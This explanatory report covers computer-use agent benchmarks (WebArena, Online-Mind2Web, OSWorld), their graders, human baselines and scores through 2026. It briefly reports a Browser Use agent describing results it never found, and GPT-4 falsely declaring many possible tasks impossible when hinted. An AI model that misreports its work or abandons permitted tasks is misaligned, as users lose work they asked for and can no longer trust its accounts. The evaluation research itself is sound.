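The tasks have three difficulty levels, based on the number of steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones 11 or more. On a sample of 100 tasks, the simple search agent solved 22% overall but only 3% of the hard ones.

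The new tasks are more varied than the old ones but no more professional. They include making a meme with a frog in it, solving a chess puzzle and estimating the federal income tax on a salary. Even finding the right driver for an Nvidia server only requires choosing the product and operating system named in the instruction.

### The judge and its agreement with people

To grade the runs, Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, which uses a language model in three stages. The model first lists the task's requirements. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps it if the rating is 3 or higher. Finally, it uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions to judge whether the run succeeded or failed.

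One task is to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car-pricing site KBB, sorted by highest price. The requirements are the make, the range of years and the sort order. Operator selected 2001 to 2012, which fails because the judge's instructions require the exact range.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final message because agents sometimes describe results they never found. In one case, Browser Use listed cars as being for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, when they were in Wisconsin and California. WebVoyager's judge reads that message, and Xue and colleagues say this led it to accept many failed runs as successes.

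At least two people labelled every run of six agents, and a third settled any disagreement. WebJudge running on OpenAI's o4-mini model matched the human verdict 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's method on the same model. WebJudge underestimated every agent's success rate when it ran on o4-mini, by 3.8 percentage points on average, and overestimated every rate when it ran on GPT-4o, by an average of 7.8 points.

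Even here, the verdict depends partly on how the agent carries out the task. Under the judge's instructions, the agent must apply certain conditions through the site's filters. Putting all the conditions in a search query counts as a failure because the results might not satisfy them, so an agent can fail even when its search finds exactly the right items.

### How far the agents fell

| Agent | Earlier WebVoyager score | Online-Mind2Web, human verdict | Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge with o4-mini |
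|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | nearly 90% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | – | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | nearly 90% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | – | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.1% | 28.0% | 27.0% |

These success rates are from April 2025. Browser Use fell by about 60 points, Agent-E by 45 and Operator by nearly 30. With 300 tasks, the margin of error for a success rate near 30% is about 5 points, so the bottom four agents are effectively tied, even though SeeAct was more than a year old by then.

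Harder tasks and stricter grading explain much of the drop in scores, and the test conditions may explain some of the rest. Xue and colleagues started each agent on the named site and told it not to use Google. They also ran Browser Use, SeeAct and Agent-E on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps. The drop undermines the idea that web tasks were nearly solved in early 2025, but because of these differences it doesn't measure how much any developer had exaggerated.

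The better agents did well on short, easy tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 90.4% of them and Operator passed 83.1%. Across all six agents, the average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 on hard ones. More than half of Operator's failures (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, such as a wrong price range or a slider in the wrong place. When Operator succeeded, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks lasted up to 44 minutes.

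### Results since 2025

Later scores are much higher, but they vary so widely with the set-up that a single current figure would be misleading. For example, Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, gives GPT-5 42.3% in the SeeAct harness, the best result there, and 32.0% in another harness. The Princeton team has since paused updates. *HyWe* (October 2026) lists the same model at 57.7%.

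The highest scores come from the companies that build agents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a 92.8% success rate for the model using only screenshots, up from 70.9% for the agent in the company's Atlas browser. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* tracker, last updated in April 2026, ranks Browser Use Cloud first at 97.0%, compared with 30.0% a year earlier for the agent it commercially succeeded. Steel.dev notes that this score and OpenAI's come from different judges and are not directly comparable.

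HyWe's October table lists GPT-5.5 at 74.7% and the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max at 68.9%. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4 but scores 18 points lower, which makes sense only if the harness, the judge or the state of the websites accounts for much of the difference. The evidence supports a large improvement since Operator's 61.3%, and agents may be close to the maximum score under favourable conditions. But the evidence doesn't show whether the best agent can complete 75% or 95% of the tasks.

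The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State, which maintains the benchmark, has tried to limit this variation. Its leaderboard rules require agents to start from the specified site and leave their own messages out of the record, and they specify o4-mini as the judge's model. The group also ranks human-graded results separately. Other researchers use their own judges. *StructAgent* (2026) used the open model Qwen3.5-27B with WebJudge's method and found that it agreed with people in 129 of 150 cases, wrongly passing 7 runs and wrongly failing 14. That is as good as the original, but a judge that is wrong on one run in seven is poorly suited to ranking agents whose scores are a few points apart. Later audits found similar problems with other graders.

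WebVoyager remains in use alongside the newer Online-Mind2Web. *OpenWebRL* (2026) found that agents still take more steps and succeed less often on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. In HyWe's table, GPT-5 beats GPT-5.5 on WebVoyager, 90.6% to 85.1%, but trails it by 17 points on Online-Mind2Web.

Both live tests need constant maintenance. For its October 2026 experiments, *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates in 64 WebVoyager travel tasks forward by three years because the original dates had passed. It then removed outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the researchers' network, which cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536. The removals alone raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. Removing 20 tasks from Online-Mind2Web raised the same agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. The researchers also waited two minutes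 between visits to the same site, since more frequent requests from one address triggered more bot checks.

In September 2026 OpenAI used Mind2Web to report speed. The launch post for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model and an updated harness completed tasks on "the Mind2Web benchmark" 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol set-up, and presents the gain as a way to hand over "time-consuming life tasks". The post gives no success rate or version for the benchmark, though measuring completion time suggests live sites rather than saved pages. For accuracy at computer use, the post's results table relies on other tests, including a new version of OSWorld.

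## 2023: WebArena and self-hosted copies of websites

Saved pages can't respond to an agent's mistakes, and live sites change between tests. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by running complete websites on their own machines and filling most of them with data from real ones. Their benchmark has 812 tasks, graded by outcome. The best agent in the original paper, based on GPT-4, completed 14.4% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of them.

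### The sites and their data

The Carnegie Mellon researchers chose the kinds of site by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Four categories stood out: shopping, discussion forums, software development and online content management. They built one site for each category from open-source software and added a map.

| Site | Software | Data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento | About 90,000 products in over 300 categories, from sources including the WebShop listings | 187 |
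| Store administration | Magento's administration pages | Sample data from the software's official guide | 182 |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories and more than 1,000 accounts that had contributed code | 180 |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States | 109 |
| Forum | Postmill, a program similar to Reddit | 95 forums, 127,390 posts and 661,781 users | 106 |
| Several sites | – | – | 48 |

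The agent can also use a calculator, a notepad, a copy of English Wikipedia from May 2023, and the manuals for GitLab and the store software. In one of the tasks that span several sites, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on the map, and write the route into a file on GitLab.

On each main site, the agent starts logged in as a user with a history. For example, the shop customer has placed more than 35 orders in two years, and the GitLab user maintains several popular projects. The instructions can therefore refer to "my" orders or projects, as real requests often do. In the administration pages, the agent is logged in as the shop's owner and can change anything.

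Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the software, its database and everything else it needs to run. If an agent deletes a product review, the researchers can delete the running copy and start a new one from the image, which brings the review back. A reset takes a few seconds to a minute. Tasks that only involve looking something up don't need a reset.

A self-hosted benchmark can still depend on outside data. In October 2026, *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of the 812 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark, because the Wikipedia data could no longer be downloaded.

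### Templates and tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves after exploring the sites, with a list of examples and a ChatGPT prompt for inspiration. A task had to take more than one or two actions, and they encouraged one another to add unusual constraints. They wrote each instruction as a template with blanks. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site with the same details as the user's account on another. Filling the blanks with Reddit and GitLab gives one task, and filling them with GitLab and the shop gives another. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, about 3.4 each.

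Tasks from one template usually require the same plan, so an agent that has learned where the store keeps its sales reports has an advantage on every task that needs one. The agent in *ActionEngine* (2026) uses this overlap by practising on one newly generated task per template and updating its map of the sites when something goes wrong. The test tasks come from the same templates but have different details.

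The overlap also widens the margin of error, as do the repeated task types in WorkArena L1. For an agent that passes 75% of the tasks, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points if all 812 results are independent, and about 5.5 points if only the 241 templates are independent.

Variants of the same task template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" means copying one repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" means finding and copying many. GPT-4 passed every variant of only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues compared.

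### How much of WebArena is work

GitLab and the administration pages account for 362 of the 812 tasks, or 45%, so WebArena is only partly a consumer benchmark. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks require specialised knowledge. An average user may not know that a merge request is a proposal to add code changes to a project, or how to create a product in a store's administration pages.

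Still, the published examples mostly require familiarity with the software rather than professional judgement. They include listing the merge requests assigned to the user, finding the customer with the most cancelled orders and deleting one person's reviews. None involves the kind of decision a developer has to make about whether to accept a merge request.

WebArena probably includes code-hosting tasks because the researchers drew on their own browser histories, and computer scientists use such sites every day. People in another profession, such as accounting, might have chosen different tasks. Benchmarks based on office work, such as WorkArena, came in 2024.

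### The graders

Each task has its own check, written by the researchers, and most checks use one of five methods.

| Method | The agent passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Its answer is identical to the reference | The customer with the most cancellations is "Samantha Jones" |
| Required phrases | Its answer contains every listed phrase | The name and email address that go with a phone number |
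| Model-judged match | GPT-4 considers its answer equivalent to the reference | Walking takes 2h58min and driving 21min |
| URL check | It ends on the right page | The list of merge requests assigned to the user |
| Page or database state | The site contains the right content afterwards | A new post in the New York forum |

The first three methods apply to questions. For the last one, a short program finds the relevant content through a database query, the site's API or a line of JavaScript on the page, then checks it for an exact match or required phrases.

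These methods can be too lenient or too strict. An agent that replied with the whole customer list would satisfy a required-phrase check, because extra text doesn't count against the agent. An exact-match check can fail a correct answer because of its wording.

The model-judged method looked reliable in the original tests. GPT-4's verdict matched the researchers' in 39 of 40 examples they checked by hand. GPT-4 was also right on all 1,800 examples in a test of whether two dates or durations in different formats meant the same thing. However, only 49 of the 82 answers that needed a model's judgement were dates or durations, so the larger test didn't cover the other 33. Later audits measured errors across all the graders.

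Some tasks are impossible, such as finding the shop's telephone number when the site doesn't give one, and the right answer to these is "N/A". The published percentages imply 36 such tasks, so an agent that answered "N/A" every time would score about 4.4%.

### One task from instruction to verdict

One instruction is to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". A successful run could go like this:

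1. The agent opens the list of forums and chooses the one for New York, whose address contains "/f/nyc".
2. It clicks the button for a new post.
3. It types a title and the text "Do I need a car in NYC?"
4. It submits the post.
5. It issues the stop action, which ends the run.

The grader finds the address of the user's latest post and checks that it contains "/f/nyc". It then opens the post and looks for the phrase "a car in NYC" in the text. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

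The agent can reach the forum by any route, but the wording of its post matters. "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail, although most people would accept it, while "I just bought a car in NYC" would pass.

### Results in 2023

Zhou and colleagues gave each model the accessibility tree, two worked examples and at most 30 steps. In the runs below, the models wrote out their reasoning before each action. Some prompts included a hint to answer "N/A" if the task seemed impossible.

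| Agent | Hint | All tasks | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 14.4% | 13.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 11.7% | 8.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Google's text-bison-001 | Yes | 5.1% | 4.0% | 27.8% |
| Students | Yes | 78.2% | 77.3% | 100% |

The hint made GPT-4 give up too easily, and it declared 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible. It passed 95 tasks with the hint, 28 of them by correctly declaring a task impossible, and 117 without it, 16 of them in the same way. Removing that one sentence from the prompt raised the score by nearly 3 percentage points. An overall score can hide how many of an agent's passes come from declaring tasks impossible.

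GPT-4 also tended to use the first relevant information it found. When asked for the best-selling product of 2022, it read the bestseller list on the administration home page, which covers only recent purchases, instead of running a sales report. In another task it repeatedly typed "DMV area" into a search box, although the accessibility tree showed the text was already there. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training on conversations had led the models to respond to the information at hand instead of exploring.

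The 78% human success rate comes from five computer science graduate students, who attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template, and took 110 seconds per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving out part of the answer, such as giving a customer's name without the email address. More careful people could therefore score higher. The margin of error is about 6 points, and the result doesn't represent the general public, many of whom have never used GitLab.

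### Scores since 2023

The table shows selected high scores on the original benchmark. The first comes from the WebArena paper, the last from NEC's paper, and the rest from Steel.dev.

| Date | System | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Original agent | GPT-4 | 14.4% |
| April 2024 | SteP | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5% |
| August 2024 | Jace AWA-1.5 | – | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Trained model based on GPT-4o | 58.1% |
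| February 2025 | IBM's CUGA | – | 61.7% |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.2% |
| May 2026 | NEC's cotomi Act | – | 75.7% |

WebTactix's developers report 74.3%, but they exclude 13 tasks. Its 594 passes are 73.2% of all 812.

*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on the full original benchmark. On the tasks that people had also attempted, its agent scored 80.4%, compared with 78.2% for the students. The paper counts 179 such tasks, rather than the 170 in the WebArena paper, so the agent's lead is about four tasks, far too few to establish that it is better than the students. The NEC team had three people check every automatic verdict because the graders passed some failed attempts and failed some successful ones. Scores taken directly from the automatic graders are therefore not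 strictly comparable with theirs.

More recent tests often use WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as a release with audited tasks and more consistent graders. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) gave success rates on this version of 73.9% for NorthCUA-Pro and 71.6% for Kimi-K3, a much larger open model. NorthCUA-Pro completed 73.3% of the 374 tasks that require changing something on a site, so its score doesn't come mainly from looking up information.

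NorthCUA-Pro scored 83.0% on store administration, well above its overall rate, so workplace use alone evidently doesn't make software harder for this agent. Tasks that combine several sites are more difficult. The agent passed more than 70% of the tasks on each individual site, but the totals imply that it completed at most 25 of the 48 multi-site tasks.

These scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026, because Steel.dev's list has no results for that autumn's leading closed models. Some published scores cover only WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that, according to *WebATLAS* (2025), researchers selected for quality. Those scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

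### Gains from models and gains from harnesses

A harness can make a large difference to the same model. Steel.dev lists four results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o:

- 13.1% in the WebArena team's own test, with the hint about impossible tasks
- 19.2% with a method that searches through possible sequences of actions
- 23.5% in BrowserGym, a standard harness for web agents
- 37.2% in WebPilot, a more elaborate harness

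Changing the model within one harness has a similar effect. Wizwand's *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)*, a collection of published scores, lists BrowserGym results from 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scores 31.5% there, 8 points higher than in Steel.dev's list, so naming the harness doesn't fully specify the test.

In NEC's experiments, the open model Gemma-4-31B had a success rate of 40.6% on 82 tasks when the harness gave it the full accessibility tree at each step. The rate rose to 53.3% when the harness also described in words what had changed on the page, such as the appearance of a Submit button. Another technique samples several possible actions at each step and takes the most common one. Combined with splitting up some of the longer tasks, it added 3.9 points on the human-tested tasks but only 1.3 on the full benchmark.

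Some harnesses include knowledge of the test sites. Oyamada and colleagues note that SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent, another high scorer, all used prompts with site-specific advice about page elements or navigation. Their own agent was given only clarifications of the answer format. Advice about where to find a setting in GitLab can help with every task made from the same template, but it won't help on an unfamiliar site. Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, describe reaching CUGA's record through repeated rounds of testing, analysis and refinement. This is sensible engineering, but repeated testing on the same sites may also tailor an agent to them.

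Better models contributed more to the rise from 14% to 61.7% than *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests. That review of agent failures attributes the rise to harnesses with separate parts for planning, acting and memory. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 58.1% for a model trained with reinforcement learning to use a screen, mouse and keyboard, compared with 36.2% for the best earlier agent of that kind. Some of the gain may come from the site-specific advice, but training probably accounts for much of it. In October 2026, NVIDIA reported 50.9% for a version of its open Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model compressed to about 24 gigabytes. That is more than three times the original GPT-4 score, although the step limit was 100 instead of 30.

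It is harder to tell how much the model and the harness each contributed to the most recent gains, because developers usually changed both at once. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)* lists January 2026 results for one model, GPT-5, on a modified version of the benchmark. They range from 26.4% in a basic harness to 86.3% in one called Eous, which also needed fewer than half as many steps. Because the tasks were modified, 86.3% isn't a WebArena record, but the range suggests that a strong model still depended heavily on its harness.

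### VisualWebArena

An agent could complete the WebArena tasks by reading text alone. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) introduced 910 new tasks that require looking at pictures. In one, the agent sees a photograph of a man and must find something like what he is wearing and add it to a wish list. A quarter of the tasks include an image in the instruction.

The researchers kept WebArena's shop and forum and added a classified advertisements site with 65,955 listings. They left out GitLab, store administration and the map as main sites because they wanted pages with many images. The benchmark is therefore much closer than WebArena to consisting only of consumer tasks. Just over half of the tasks take place in the shop.

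Text checks can't determine whether a shirt is green, so Koh and colleagues added two visual graders. In the wish-list task, a small vision model called BLIP-2 checks whether the chosen product is a polo shirt and whether it is green. The other grader measures how similar an image on the site is to a reference image. They also added a text check that fails answers containing forbidden phrases, so an agent can't pass by listing everything.

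| Agent | What it received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | Tree and written image captions | 12.8% |
| GPT-4V | Tree, captions and screenshot | 15.1% |
| GPT-4V | Captions and screenshot with numbered elements | 16.4% |
| Seven college students | The web page (230 tasks) | 88.7% |

More than half of the improvement over plain text came from the captions, which a text-only model can read. The numbered boxes added only 1.3 points overall. They helped on the forum, where the success rate rose from 12.4% to 17.1%, but not in the shop. Koh and colleagues suggest that the boxes help most where many small images are close together.

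BLIP-2 also generated the captions. If it misidentified a blue shirt as green, the agent could buy the wrong shirt and BLIP-2 could then mark the purchase as correct, so the automatic scores of agents that used captions may be slightly too high.

The best agent did worse on tasks that required reading text inside images, passing 13.4% of them and 16.9% of the others. It did better when the instruction included an image (19.0%) than when it didn't (14.9%), so handling a picture in the request wasn't the main obstacle. The students failed in different ways, sometimes putting an item in the shopping basket instead of the wish list, or giving up after searching for a particular image for 5 to 10 minutes. Koh and colleagues expected that a strong agent could eventually beat people on such exhaustive searches.

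## 2024: OSWorld and tasks on a full desktop

WebArena's agents worked only in a browser, so they could not edit a photograph, repair a slide deck or change a system setting. OSWorld, by Xie and colleagues, most of them at the University of Hong Kong, gave agents a full desktop computer with ordinary programs installed and set them 369 tasks. In April 2024 the best agent scored 12.24%, and computer science students scored 72.36%. By August 2026 the highest verified score was 90.2%, on a repaired version of the tasks.

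### The virtual machine

Each attempt takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and runs as a program on a real computer. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the real computer is unharmed. Restoring a snapshot of the virtual machine's complete state undoes whatever the last agent did.

The machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Ubuntu avoids Windows' copyright restrictions, but only about 3% of desktop computers used Linux in 2023, compared with 69.5% for Windows. Xie and colleagues used OSWorld's 43 Windows tasks to test whether results on Ubuntu carry over to Windows. GPT-4V scored 4.88% on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, and the researchers took a correlation of 0.7 between the two systems as evidence that results carry over. This evidence is weak because 2.55% of 43 tasks is about one task.

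People often want help halfway through a job, so many OSWorld tasks start with a document or web page already open. Each task sets this up with a small configuration file, because separate snapshots for every starting state would take up gigabytes. The harness restores a shared snapshot, downloads the files the task needs, and runs commands that open them, resize windows or turn to a particular slide. The 369 tasks have 302 different starting states, and each setup took about an hour to write.

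### Inputs and actions

The agent can receive a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot of the entire screen, including the mouse pointer. It can also receive the accessibility tree, which for a full desktop is usually more than a million tokens long. OSWorld filters this tree to keep only visible, usable elements and a few facts about each, such as its name and position. After filtering, about 90% of the trees fit into 6,000 tokens.

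The agent acts by writing short Python scripts that use pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. For example, `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies the selected text. Because the actions are code, one action can press a key 20 times in a loop. The agent can also return WAIT to pause, DONE to finish or FAIL for an impossible task.

This covers almost everything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard, including opening a terminal and typing commands. One task asked the agent to use GIMP to cut a two-second section out of a video. The agent instead opened a terminal and produced the clip with a command-line video tool.

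### Where the tasks came from

Nine computer science students, all co-authors of the paper, spent about 1,800 hours over three months writing and checking the tasks. They searched software manuals, forums such as Reddit and Super User, YouTube and TikTok tutorials, online courses and blogs for problems people really have with their computers. They favoured popular and helpful posts, judging by views and votes. For each task, they wrote an instruction and prepared the necessary files. Two other co-authors attempted every task before it went into the benchmark.

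Few online examples involved several programs at once, so the students brainstormed many of the 101 multi-application tasks. In one, the agent must extract the charts from an emailed document and upload them to Google Drive as numbered images. A further 84 tasks came from five earlier datasets, including Mind2Web and collections of spreadsheet, slide and command-line tasks. These 84 include 26 of the 46 Chrome tasks, most of them probably from Mind2Web.

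Forums and tutorials are a poor sample of what people do at work, because they mostly record what confuses people. Someone posts a question when they can't find a feature, and a tutorial usually teaches one technique. An accountant's monthly routine is unlikely to appear in either, since the accountant already knows how to do it.

Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible. They require features that a program has dropped or that never existed, although real users had asked about them, and the correct response is FAIL. Ten of the 26 GIMP tasks and five of the 23 VS Code tasks are of this kind. An agent that always answered FAIL would score 8.1% on the whole benchmark and 38% on the GIMP tasks.

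### Mostly consumer tasks

The table sorts the published examples by the knowledge they require.

| Application | Tasks | Example | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | List each name in a column only once | Consumer, some office skill |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | Show a presentation on one monitor, without the presenter's view | Consumer |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | Insert a screenshot at the cursor | Consumer |
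| Chrome | 46 | Delete the tracking data that Amazon has saved | Consumer |
| GIMP | 26 | Make a picture's background transparent | Mostly consumer |
| Ubuntu itself | 24 | Install Spotify | Consumer, some technical |
| VS Code | 23 | Install an extension that helps document code | Professional, but simple |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | Turn a video the right way up | Consumer |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | Send emails about discounts to their own folder | Consumer |
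| Several applications | 101 | Copy a table from an invoice into a spreadsheet | Mixed |

OSWorld uses mainly open-source programs that run on Ubuntu and are popular enough to have plenty of tutorials. These criteria rule out Photoshop and most commercial engineering software, and the list includes no accounting or computer-aided design programs.

Xie and colleagues classify 49 tasks, or 13% of the benchmark, as "Professional". These tasks use VS Code and GIMP. In an appendix, they also count the three LibreOffice programs as professional, which raises the total to 166 tasks, or 45%. Neither figure measures occupational knowledge. A financial analyst and a student planning a holiday both use spreadsheets, and most of the published Calc examples are tasks the student might need to do.

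XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, acknowledged in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that limited time and resources had led it to choose common programs. It also said it had held back on tasks that take a long time or need deep expertise in professional software.

### How the graders read files and settings

Desktop programs store their results in many different places, so OSWorld needed more checking methods than WebArena, which used only a few general ones. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions and spent about two hours per task on grading. Each grader has one part that fetches evidence from the virtual machine and another that checks it.

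For office tasks, the script usually opens the saved file and compares it with a correct version, or looks up one property, such as the page style. For Chrome, it connects to the running browser and can read the cookies or the address of the open tab. VS Code tasks rely partly on an extension that the researchers wrote to report the editor's internal state. In Thunderbird, some tasks require the agent to prepare an email but not send it, so the script reads the open message through the accessibility tree. When the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the script looks up the current value at grading time.

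Most results are pass or fail, but a grader can award a fraction of a point. The original top score of 12.24% corresponds to 45.17 tasks out of 369, so OSWorld's "success rate" includes a little partial credit.

The graders also check only what the instruction asked for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they paid little attention to side effects, so an agent could produce the right spreadsheet, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

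### One VS Code task in full

In one OSWorld task, the agent has to turn off the warnings that VS Code often shows Python programmers when it can't find a library their code imports.

1. The harness restores the snapshot and prepares VS Code.
2. The agent clicks the gear icon in the corner and chooses Settings.
3. It types "python" into the settings search box.
4. It clicks a link to `settings.json`, the text file that holds the user's preferences.
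5. It types a line that sets `reportMissingImports` to "none", saves the file with Ctrl+S and returns DONE.
6. The grader reads the settings file and checks that the value is correct.

A GPT-4V agent passed by taking these steps. Another version of the agent, which received screenshots with numbered boxes around the elements, looked for the option in the settings menus but couldn't work out where to click, and failed. Using the menus would also have passed, because they change the same file.

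This is a professional task in the sense that only programmers are likely to want it. But it only involves changing one setting, which a beginner could do by following an online answer. The agent doesn't have to decide whether turning off the warnings is a good idea.

### Who set the human baseline

The human participants were college students majoring in computer science. According to Xie and colleagues, they had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before, although at least some had probably used Chrome. Their 72.36% success rate corresponds to 267 of the 369 tasks, with a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. The median time per task was 112 seconds.

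The students did best in Impress, where they completed 80.9% of the tasks, and worst in Thunderbird, where they completed seven of 15. They succeeded on 84.9% of tasks that took less than a minute and 49.6% of those that took more than three. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because people take longer when they get stuck.

For comparison, the researchers tested people in the same way on 100 WebArena tasks and measured 88% accuracy and a median time of 35 seconds. The WebArena team's students had scored 78% on a different sample, so human baselines from small groups can evidently differ by ten points on the same benchmark.

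An agent "above human level" on OSWorld has done better than computer science students working in unfamiliar programs. People who use LibreOffice or GIMP every day would probably score higher, but the study didn't select participants for that experience. The students' 72% also comes from the original tasks and graders. They would score higher on the current version if later repairs removed errors that had counted against them.

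### The first agents

The table shows the best overall result for each type of input in the 2024 paper. "Daily" covers Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird.

| Agent | Input | Ubuntu | Office | Daily | Professional | Several apps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 20.8% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 26.5% | 3.0% | 12.24% |
| GPT-4V | Tree and screenshot | 16.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 18.4% | 4.6% | 12.17% |
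| GPT-4V | Numbered boxes on the screenshot | 8.3% | 8.6% | 22.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 11.77% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Screenshot | 8.3% | 3.6% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 2.1% | 5.80% |
| Students | The screen | 75.0% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 72.36% |

GPT-4's best category was the "professional" one, but 15 of its 49 tasks are impossible. An agent that always answered FAIL would have scored 30.6% in that category, more than GPT-4 did, and would have beaten every screenshot-only agent on the whole benchmark. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, including Gemini Pro in the screenshot test, gained points on impossible tasks because they gave up readily.

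The agents' main weakness was grounding. The researchers examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had made a sensible plan. Numbered boxes, which had helped slightly in VisualWebArena, did not improve GPT-4V's score here. A spreadsheet has so many cells that the boxes clutter the screen, and some tasks need a precise position inside an element.

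The agents were also sensitive to changes on the screen. On 28 tasks where GPT-4V had a success rate of about 51%, moving or shrinking the windows, or opening irrelevant programs, cut its performance by more than 60%. The students' results varied much less across categories, with only about five points between their best and worst.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

OSWorld runs on the researchers' own machines, but many of its Chrome tasks visit live websites, which kept changing. Other faults had been there from the start. By mid-2025, AI companies and research groups had reported about 300 problems, even though its developers had spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its first release. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs and released OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025.

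| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A website changed its layout | The grader could no longer read the page's HTML | Check the page's address instead |
| A website blocked agents | The ticket seller SeatGeek | Use a similar site, Ticketek |
| Bookings became unavailable | A four-month booking period | Extend it to at least eight months |
| An instruction was ambiguous | "Resize" could mean the image or one layer of it | Clarify the wording or accept more answers |
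| A grader rejected correct work | Double spacing for two paragraphs, but not for the empty line between them | Accept both versions |
| The setup ran too fast | The script moved the cursor before Writer had loaded the document | Wait for each program to open |

Some tasks that the OSWorld team had considered impossible turned out to be possible. For instance, the team thought VS Code could not show a custom background, but agents found an extension that does it. In such cases, the team could either accept the new solution or restrict the instruction to built-in features.

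XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone to keep scores roughly continuous. Results from before and after July 2025 are still not strictly comparable, and the new graders give partial credit for some documents that previously passed or failed outright.

XLANG Lab also changed how scores get onto its leaderboard. Some laboratories had been running modified copies of the benchmark, and XLANG Lab suspected that some had altered tasks to get higher scores. To verify a result, its staff now run the agent themselves or, for institutions they trust, accept full records of the runs. The tests can now use 50 virtual machines at once on cloud servers, which cuts the time for a test from more than ten hours to minutes.

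Eight tasks that use Google Drive still fail to load on some networks. Xie and colleagues allow developers to leave them out, so a score may cover 361 tasks or 369. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the tasks and found faults that remained after the repairs.

### Scores for single models

The official leaderboard lists models separately from "agentic frameworks", which combine one or more models in a fixed workflow. Often one model plans and a second finds where to click. The next table shows verified results for single models that worked from screenshots, without the accessibility tree or a separate way to run code. The figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results made on 7 August 2026.

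| Date | Model | Step limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | 100 | 80.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

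Holo3 was the first single model on this list to beat the students' score by a clear margin. It is a specialised model, trained specifically for computer use.

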